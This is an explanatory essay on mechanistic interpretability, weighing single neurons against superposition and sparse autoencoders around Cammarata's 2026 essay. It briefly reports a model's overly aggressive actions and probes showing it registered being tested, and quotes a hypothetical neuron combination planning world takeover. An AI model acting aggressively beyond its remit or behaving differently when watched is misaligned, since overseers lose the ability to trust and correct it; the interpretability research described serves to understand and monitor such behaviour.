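# Keeping or dropping a theory of neural network internals when the instruments cannot resolve it

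## What researchers look for inside a network, and what limits their instruments

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Training sets those numbers automatically, so engineers do not know beforehand what any part of the network will do. Researchers search for parts with a stable meaning, but they often find a part that responds to two things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Either the unit does two unrelated jobs, or the two kinds of picture share something that researchers missed.

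Much of the field accepted the first reading and stopped treating single units as the thing to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued for the second in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had co-written some of the early papers that convinced the field of the first reading. Both readings fit the pictures that make the unit respond, so the disagreement is partly about the network and partly about the instruments.

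### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. A neuron is one computing unit in a layer. For a given input it outputs a single number, called its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.

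Current language models are transformers, which alternate attention, which moves information between words, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word's numbers separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, define a neuron as one unit in the middle layer of an MLP. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. In many recent models the activation can be negative, and the neuron then adds the same list with its signs reversed. The two cases may mean different things, so some researchers count them separately, as two neuron poles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026)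 describes a pole as "each sign of a neuron's activation".

A network can represent a concept across several neurons at once. Suppose a layer has three neurons, as in an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten. A researcher feeds the model many texts about cats, averages each neuron's activation and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is an axis, these numbers mark a point, and the arrow from zero to that point is a direction in activation space. That direction may stand for cats even though no single neuron does. Olah, an influential Anthropic researcher, traces the idea back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features in general correspond to directions.

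Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the architecture gives researchers a reason to start with neurons, even if any direction can carry meaning. A network applies its non-linear step (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance) to each neuron separately, but not to other directions. Features can therefore line up with neurons, but they don't have to.

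The word "feature" has no settled definition. Bereska and Gavves describe a feature as a unit of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, but they concede that the notion is elusive. Researchers also use the word more loosely for a property of the input that the network supposedly represents as a unit, such as a curve in an image. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single thing and polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation. Superposition is one explanation for it, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

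An explanatory picture is a claim about what the basic parts of a system are and how they fit together. One such picture is that each neuron in a network represents one concept. A rival picture is that the network spreads many concepts over shared neurons, and another is that it has no single natural unit.

### How the main instruments work

The simplest instrument is a sorted list. A researcher runs a large collection of images or texts through the network, records one neuron's activation on each, and looks at the inputs with the highest values. If they all show dogs, the researcher labels the neuron "dog". With image networks, researchers often look at the inputs that lower a unit's activation most as well as those that raise it most. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that even studies of how units combine usually rely on such images to describe each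 unit. Researchers must also decide where to cut off the list. Cammarata describes a neuron whose strongest activations concern the Titanic, while inputs further down the list concern other voyages and the steam engines of the period.

Feature visualisation uses a synthetic image instead of a collection of photographs, so the result does not depend on which photographs the collection contains. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Constraints usually keep the picture from turning into static. Early work did this mainly for single neurons. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* extended it to combinations of neurons, and one atlas suggested that a network was using noodles to tell a wok from a frying pan. Adding noodles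 to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time. For text, which has no pixels to adjust, Tigges and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of neurons and had it write passages to match. Those passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept in advance, collects activations for inputs with and without it, and finds a direction that separates the two groups. She then measures how far the activation for a new input points in that direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic built a probe for signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview registered being in a test, and found such signs between 8% and 17% of the time. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe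 a parallel in human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorise it.

To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to intervene. In ablation, the researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average, and measures how much worse the output gets. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a language model with 35 billion parameters, leaving some always-active parts alone, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In activation patching, the researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then on "The Colosseum is in", copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it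 does, that activation carried part of the difference between the two sentences. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way.

Knowing that part of a network affects behaviour does not establish what role it plays. Astral Codex Ten recounts that when Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos during episodes of overly aggressive action, it found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, so they had apparently been contributing to decisions to hold back.

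Researchers can't practically read the lists for hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so they have a language model write a short description of each neuron from its top-activating passages. A second model uses only the description to predict where the neuron will activate in new text, and researchers score the description by how closely the predictions match the real activations. This description covers what activates the neuron, which can differ from how the neuron affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John", both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's automated description does not mention the name.

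In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe whole activations rather than single neurons. One language model turns an activation into text, a second rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on.

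### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on many activations from the network under study. Its design is based on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers use the SAE to try to recover that list.

Write $x$ for one activation, a list of $n$ numbers. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $f$ with $m$ entries, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

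$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_e$ determine which activations switch on which entries of $f$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds these directions together in the amounts that $f$ gives. The $m$ columns make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

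$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i|$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, penalises the SAE for losing information about $x$. Without it, a code made entirely of zeros would minimise the loss. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity in $f$ and pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Without it, a dictionary with $m = 2n$ entries could copy the neurons, using one entry for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values, and reveal nothing new. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Practitioners also fix or limit the length of the decoder's columns, because training could otherwise shrink $f$ and lengthen the columns to match, lowering the penalty without making $f$ sparser.

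The loss rewards a compact and accurate reconstruction, but neither of its terms measures meaning. Researchers label each dictionary entry afterward by looking at its top-activating examples, much as they would label a neuron. This is a reasonable way to find features if the network really does build its activations from a few of them at a time, but the SAE will return a dictionary even if the network doesn't.

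### Where the resolution goes

GPT-2 XL is a language model with 307,200 neurons and publicly available weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of those neurons in 2023, and that in 2026, using newer AI tools on the same network, he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning.

For a neural network, resolution is an instrument's ability to tell apart two different structures proposed by rival accounts. A researcher can read every weight and activation of GPT-2 XL exactly and repeat a run as often as she likes, so poor resolution here differs from the blur of a weak microscope. A sorted list of cat and car photographs has poor resolution because it would look the same whether the neuron held two unrelated concepts or detected one shared shape. Hu and colleagues make dependence on measurement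 the starting principle of their framework, before any question about mechanisms. In practice, instruments lose resolution for five reasons.

What researchers see in a network depends partly on the unit they choose. Suppose that in a layer with two neurons, cats produce the activations (1, 1) and cars produce (1, −1). The first neuron looks mixed because its activation is 1 for both, but the sum of the two activations is 2 for cats and 0 for cars. Each concept has its own direction, even though the first neuron responds to both. Bereska and Gavves call this kind of misalignment between neurons and directions the trivial explanation of polysemanticity. Neurons can still be a useful unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to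 treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis to test.

Researchers can also miss a neuron's second meaning if their inputs contain no example of it. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. A small sample of text could easily miss the tornado response. Shone and Dunlap say the field moved away from neurons partly because of an earlier finding that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset.

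With an SAE, the researcher also sets the size of the dictionary, so the number of features in it partly reflects that choice. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of network internals, has one dictionary with 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and another with 3,072 for the same layer. The larger one can divide among eight features what the smaller one has to cover with one. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a relative of the SAE on the same model, with 49,152 features per layer because the team chose to make the dictionary 64 times as wide as the layer.

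A neuron's description also depends on the skill of whoever writes it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata on a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some web addresses in Base64 (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits) and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too. Software can also miss such patterns. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the text before each activation, but the neuron often fired because "boat" was about to come next.

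Even with a good description, someone has to decide whether it names one thing or two. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes an imaginary culture with separate concepts for a pedestrian gate and a vehicle gate, whose members might think the English word "gate" has two meanings. Cammarata admits that his own percentages depend on choices like this, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata draws the line too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) replace the reader's judgment with a score for how distinctly a neuron's activations differ from one concept to another, but the score still depends on which concepts they compare.

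### Three ways to go on

A researcher whose results fit two theories can keep the one she has and improve her tools. Cammarata takes this approach. He holds that neurons are the right unit of analysis and attributes most of the apparent mixing in them to weak instruments, poor descriptions and faults in older architectures.

A researcher can also accept the bad results as evidence against the theory and replace it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) treats polysemantic neurons as the obstacle that stopped the original attempt to reverse-engineer that network, and uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that weren't visible in individual neurons.

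A researcher can also set the theory aside and judge each method by what it helps people do. Astral Codex Ten describes researchers moving in this direction after 2025, when they gave up hope of "One True Technique" and began to use probes, SAEs and text descriptions side by side. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap applied the same standard to neurons. They found that neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally do so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

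## The case for keeping single neurons as the unit

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and four co-authors published *Zoom In*, the opening paper of the Circuits programme, which set out to explain InceptionV1 piece by piece. They proposed studying the network roughly as a biologist studies cells, examining single neurons and even single weights and spending thousands of hours tracing the connections. They were surprised to find that the connections made sense. A circle detector took input from curve detectors in earlier layers, a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows.

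The connections between neurons give researchers a way to check their labels. A researcher might label a neuron "dog head" because the photographs that activate it most show dogs. If the neuron also has large positive weights from a snout detector and almost none from the wheel detectors, those weights support the label without depending on how anyone reads the photographs. The weights in InceptionV1 run from neuron to neuron, so a researcher who uses a different unit has to work out the connections again.

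Cammarata and several colleagues then devoted an article, *Curve Detectors* (2020), to one family of neurons that respond to curves. They claimed that these neurons are not polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function. Besides looking at the images that activated the neurons most, they classified images at lower levels of activation, where a second function would be more likely to show, and concluded that any such function would have to be rare. Edges and angles did activate the neurons weakly, but the team explained this as a natural consequence of how the network detects curves. Together, the neurons covered every orientation of curve.

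Curve detectors sit near the input, where there is less to detect, but even there researchers could not interpret every neuron. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer, and found that at least some of the unexplained neurons help to represent interpretable features. A supporter of single neurons as the unit can accept this result, since a neuron that is hard to label alone may still have an intelligible role alongside others. But it does mean that labelling neurons one at a time was incomplete even where it worked best.

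### The cat-and-car neuron

The method had problems in deeper layers. The best-known case is the cat-and-car unit, unit 55 in layer 4e (4e:55). Its standard description, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeated in 2023, also includes cat legs.

Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors had considered and rejected the idea that the things activating neuron 4e:55 shared some property. Their evidence came from diversified feature visualisation, in which a researcher generates several synthetic images together and optimises them both to activate the neuron and to differ from one another. The images for 4e:55 showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The team took this to rule out a subtle common feature.

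The images could not establish that much. Diversified visualisation is good at finding the different things that activate a neuron, but a researcher still has to notice any outline they share, and may not look for one after sorting the pictures into cats and cars. Olah's earlier work was more careful on this point. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) says that many neurons in layer 4e react to multiple concepts, but that these are "usually still visually similar".

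Cammarata went back to the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asked what one thing it might show. He saw a V, the pointed outline shared by a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent on the model.

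An idea that comes from looking at one set of pictures needs testing on others. Head Topics reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate it, and Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

The pool table and the flame are much better evidence for Cammarata's reading than the other examples, because they contain a V and resemble neither a cat nor a car. A fox looks like a cat and a bullet train looks a bit like a car, so a neuron with two unrelated functions could easily respond to both. The dobermann and the snail are neither cats nor cars, so both readings predict no response to them. The inhibition by round shapes also favours Cammarata's reading, because there is no obvious reason to expect it if a cat detector and a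 car detector merely shared a neuron. A more direct test would use bare V shapes, and then cats and cars posed so that no V appears. Cammarata's reading also has to account for the cat legs in the original description, which don't obviously form a V.

Cammarata first stated flatly that this was a V-shape neuron, not a cat and car neuron. He revised the essay on 30 October and, according to Head Topics, accepted that the neuron still detects cats and cars, presenting the V as the feature they share. This is a real concession, because a neuron that responded equally to every V would clearly have one job, while one that detects cats and cars because both are V-shaped could reasonably be catalogued as having one meaning or two. The remaining dispute is over why the same neuron came to detect both.

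Cammarata always thought the more important question was whether the network put closely related uses in one neuron because they are similar or because it had run out of room. He doesn't think it matters much whether those uses count as one meaning.

The practical lesson Cammarata draws from this episode, as quoted by thezvi, is to describe a puzzling neuron without using groups of nouns. A description like "cats and cars" leaves out what the cats and cars are doing in the picture. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared across dogs, cars and other objects, and that to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. If he is right, 4e:55 is one of many neurons that researchers had wrongly classified by object.

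*Zoom In* also presented a circuit as evidence of mixing, and Cammarata now takes that back too. The circuit showed a car feature in one layer apparently spreading into a set of dog neurons in the next. He and Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which would make it of little use as storage. This argument is stronger than the one about the V because it concerns connections rather than the interpretation of pictures. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah published, and he knows of no other with the right shape.

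### How a neuron could collect related meanings

Cammarata uses recursive generalization to explain why some neurons still respond to several things after a careful look. During training, a neuron that starts with one meaning grows related offshoots, which can grow offshoots of their own. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between the letters and the phrase, but "diy" connects them because it contains the letters and abbreviates the phrase.

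He traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a paper he worked on with Goh, Voss and others. They studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, and found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and also to spiders. The two look very different, but anyone who knows the character can see the link. Similarly, the inputs to the "pr" neuron described earlier look unrelated until the reader knows what the model has learned about them, in this case that the Base64 and Bengali passages also contain "pr".

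Superposition also allows a neuron to have several meanings, so finding several does not favour either account. The accounts differ over why the meanings share a neuron. In superposition, a network that is short of neurons groups unrelated things because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked about as well, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the grouping. In recursive generalization, the things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so the grouping is a clue to what the network has learned.

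With a little imagination, a person can link almost any two concepts, and can get from "iy" to home repairs in only two steps. A plausible link proposed after seeing the finished neuron is therefore weak evidence that one meaning is an offshoot of another. The neuron's history during training is better evidence. If the hypothesis is right, copies of the network saved during training should show the meanings arriving in order, each one close to something the neuron already detected. Cammarata says that he has now watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, picked the least legible neurons he could find and followed them. They took on new meanings that he considers reasonable neighbours of the old ones, so the result depends heavily on his judgment.

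If networks pack unrelated features into one neuron because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should do it more. Cammarata trained an improved version of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that it was broadly legible at every size. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had neurons for specific cars. This is his most direct evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because they predict different results for small networks. But it comes from one family of image models, and a language model may have to store far more than an image classifier does.

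### Five reasons a neuron can look mixed

Cammarata argues that "polysemantic" often describes the observer more than the neuron, since it means only that nobody has a good explanation yet. He lists five possible causes, which thezvi quotes. The tools may be bad, or the explanations that people or software write with them may be. The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or training data. The neuron may have branched through recursive generalization, or it may really hold unrelated things in superposition.

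The Titanic neuron described earlier looked mixed because the tool was bad. In the "cats and cars" case, according to Cammarata, the pictures were fine and the mistake was in the explanation.

Cammarata's main example of bad learning is the last layer of InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied it, they could interpret almost none of its neurons, which helped persuade the field that deep networks were hopelessly tangled. He now blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. He kept the model's size and training data the same and applied changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. Because both networks had the same number of neurons, a shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference.

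Of the causes of unreadable neurons, only superposition gives a researcher a reason to stop using neurons as the unit. Better tools and descriptions can deal with the first two causes, and a better architecture can deal with the third. Branching makes a neuron's description longer, but the neuron can still serve as the unit. In 2020, researchers who found an unreadable neuron tended to assume superposition was the cause, and Cammarata complains that they, himself included, skipped the ordinary explanations. A defender of neurons can make the opposite mistake by always attributing the next unreadable neuron to one of the four harmless causes.

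### From single neurons to the whole network

The essay builds these points into an argument with four steps, which thezvi quotes:

1. Networks have one learning principle, generalization, or near enough that the exceptions don't matter for study. Nothing therefore stops researchers from doing ordinary science on neurons without untangling them first.
2. With modern models and tools, this science goes much better than most people expect.
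3. Understanding compounds, so the work gets easier as the map of the network fills in. A network's own mechanisms should at least be part of the toolkit.
4. This might be most of what the field needs, and interpretability might be far more tractable than people have assumed, possibly soon.

Cammarata calls only the fourth step "highly speculative", although he presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis. The second step rests largely on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Critics such as Nanda attribute this figure partly to a loose definition.

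The third step depends on the connections between neurons. Suppose a neuron's top images fit two labels, "dog head" and "furry cushion". If researchers have already labelled the neurons that feed it, they can see that it takes input from neurons for snouts and tongues, which rules out "furry cushion". If they have labelled the neurons that it feeds, they can check whether later layers use it to recognise dogs. Each label rules out some labels for the neurons connected to it.

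thezvi also quotes two stronger claims that Cammarata draws from this. The first is that size helps. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each of them has more neighbours to constrain it. He mentions a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and says that neurons for feelings and social cues of this kind are among the most common that he and his colleagues have found. The second is that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. A researcher who goes looking for "deception" brings a rough human category to a network that may have divided the territory differently. Cammarata would rather map everything and then see which parts contribute to deceptive behaviour.

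The crossword comparison also shows a weakness. A wrong label can spread errors through the map, just as a wrong answer in a crossword spoils the answers that cross it. Vague labels also constrain their neighbors less than precise ones do. "Things to do with animals" rules out very little compared with "snout", and a map full of such vague labels could be consistent without being right. The third step therefore relies on the second. If loose descriptions pass the audits, more of the map will be labeled, but the rest won't become much easier to label.

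Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one for socks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, says Cammarata accepts that the importance of neuron combinations is still an open question. He also said that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with the first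 step, since a network can be readable in principle even if people have read hardly any of it. It is harder to reconcile with the hope in the fourth step that the work might be nearly done soon.

Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products, and IBTimes UK gives its valuation in February 2026 as $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* ties the company's plans for engineering frontier AI systems to progress in understanding them. The company benefits if customers and investors believe that models are understandable, but it has less obvious reason to prefer neurons to other units. For *understanding and steering llama 3*, Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B and used the resulting features to change the model's behaviour, which is the approach that the essay now calls unnecessary. Cammarata is also arguing against his own papers and his earlier pessimism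 about the field, which came from that work, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. The commercial interest is therefore a reason for caution mainly about the fourth step, which makes the most hopeful claim on the least evidence.

### The technical results of November 2026

Goodfire published the companion paper on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, describe three ways neurons could have failed as a unit. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions made sense. Each neuron might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neuron fires. Stating these possibilities in advance makes the claim easier to test than it was in the essay.

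They also switched from grouping a neuron's activations by topic to grouping them by computational role, because whether two texts are about the same thing depends on the reader. A role is defined by which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons in the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had either one role or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions were also most precise in that range. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison.

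Tigges and colleagues claim less than the essay does. They write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and reject the idea that every neuron means one thing. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. This is enough to justify studying neurons, but it does not establish the essay's first step, because the claim would also be true of a neuron with three unrelated functions.

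Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program provided support from outside Goodfire. They studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure doesn't count neurons that contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next. They also addressed the objection that networks spread each fact over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can involve many neurons and still be readable one neuron at a time.

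The companion paper's sparsity figures all came from one model, and inneratom-ai applied the measure to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It tested how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues had reported. In all four families of dense models (which run every neuron on every token), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. For Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Those shares are well above the companion paper's 7.8%, though that figure came from a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its neurons on each token. But the number of neurons needed rose with size, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Larger models may well have narrower neurons that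 are easier to label, as Cammarata says, but explaining a single prediction means reading far more of them.

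## The case for hidden features spread across neurons

A language model has to predict text about far more things than there are neurons in any one of its layers. If each thing needed its own neuron, the network could not represent most of them. Superposition would avoid this limit by representing each thing with a combination of shared neurons, and its supporters think networks learn to do this during training.

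Researchers doubted that single neurons were the right units to interpret before they had this explanation. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of neurons in image networks were about as easy to interpret as single neurons. Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns in each neuron they examined in a small language model. Neither result explains why a network would mix several features in one neuron.

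### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very simple network to find out, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. The entries of $W^{T}W$ measure how much each pair of directions overlaps, which is also how much one active feature leaks into the reading of another. ReLU removes negative leaks, and training can make the offsets $b$ negative to remove small positive ones. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance $I_i$:

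$$L = \sum_{x}\sum_{i} I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

One version had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the two most important features as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

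Suppose the arrows all have length one. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Other pairs overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings before the offset and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. An offset of −0.31 clears the two false readings but lowers the correct one to 0.69. The network can correct this by making every arrow about 1.2 times as long, which multiplies each overlap by 1.45, and using an offset of −0.45. The final readings are then 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which match the feature values exactly.

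The network misreads features when two are active at once. If they are neighbours, both readings come out too high, at 1.45. If features 1 and 3 are active, their arrows partly cancel and the sum points at feature 2, which lies between them. The network then reads feature 2 at 0.45 and misses both active features. In Astral Codex Ten's example of five concepts in two neurons, "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

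These errors matter little if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one is active, the chance that at least one of the other four is active too is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Two or more are active together on only about 2% of all inputs. A network that avoided overlap by keeping just two features would miss an active feature on about 14% of inputs. But if each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active together on 81% of inputs.

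Larger networks can overlap features with less interference. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbouring directions in the pentagon.

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the network has fewer dimensions than features. But Elhage and colleagues put the features into the data themselves, and the main version of the network only stores them. A real network also has to compute with its features, which may not be independent, so the toy model doesn't establish whether real networks use superposition.

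### Why mixed neurons are not enough

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In the earlier example with cats at (1, 1) and cars at (1, −1), the layer has as many neurons as features, so a researcher can separate the two concepts by rotating the axes. Under superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Methods that look for a better rotation may therefore work in cases like the cat and car example but fail under superposition.

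Training can also leave neurons mixed for no useful reason. Small networks that learn to compute absolute values can end up with mixed neurons even when they have enough neurons to handle every number separately without error. Or the network may use a code with no meaningful parts, much as a computer file can store a picture in bits that mean nothing individually.

The observer may also lack the concept that connects the things a neuron responds to. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might call a neuron polysemantic because it responds both to heat and to two gases mixing, while a physicist would recognise entropy. This is close to Cammarata's argument about the V, except that a direction could represent the missing concept as easily as a neuron could.

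A better case for superposition would find more meaningful directions than the layer has dimensions, and show by intervention that the network uses them.

### Looking for the features in trained networks

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs on those neurons' activations. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096, eight per neuron.

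A human rater scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Cammarata notes that a score of 0 means the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron.

One of the features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

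Cammarata objects that this was a small model and that researchers now have better tools. The first point is a good one, because a one-layer network with 512 neurons is under unusually strong pressure to use each neuron for several features, so it may not represent larger models. The second is a weaker explanation of the gap between the neuron and feature scores, because the rater had the same kind of evidence for both, and poor tools should have lowered both scores.

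The comparison may still have been biased towards the features. An SAE's sparsity penalty pushes it towards entries that are active on few inputs, and a narrow set of inputs is easier to label. SAEs can also produce readable entries from networks with random weights, so a high readability score doesn't show that a feature plays a part in the computation.

Interventions give stronger evidence of that. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When they held that entry at ten times its maximum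 activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

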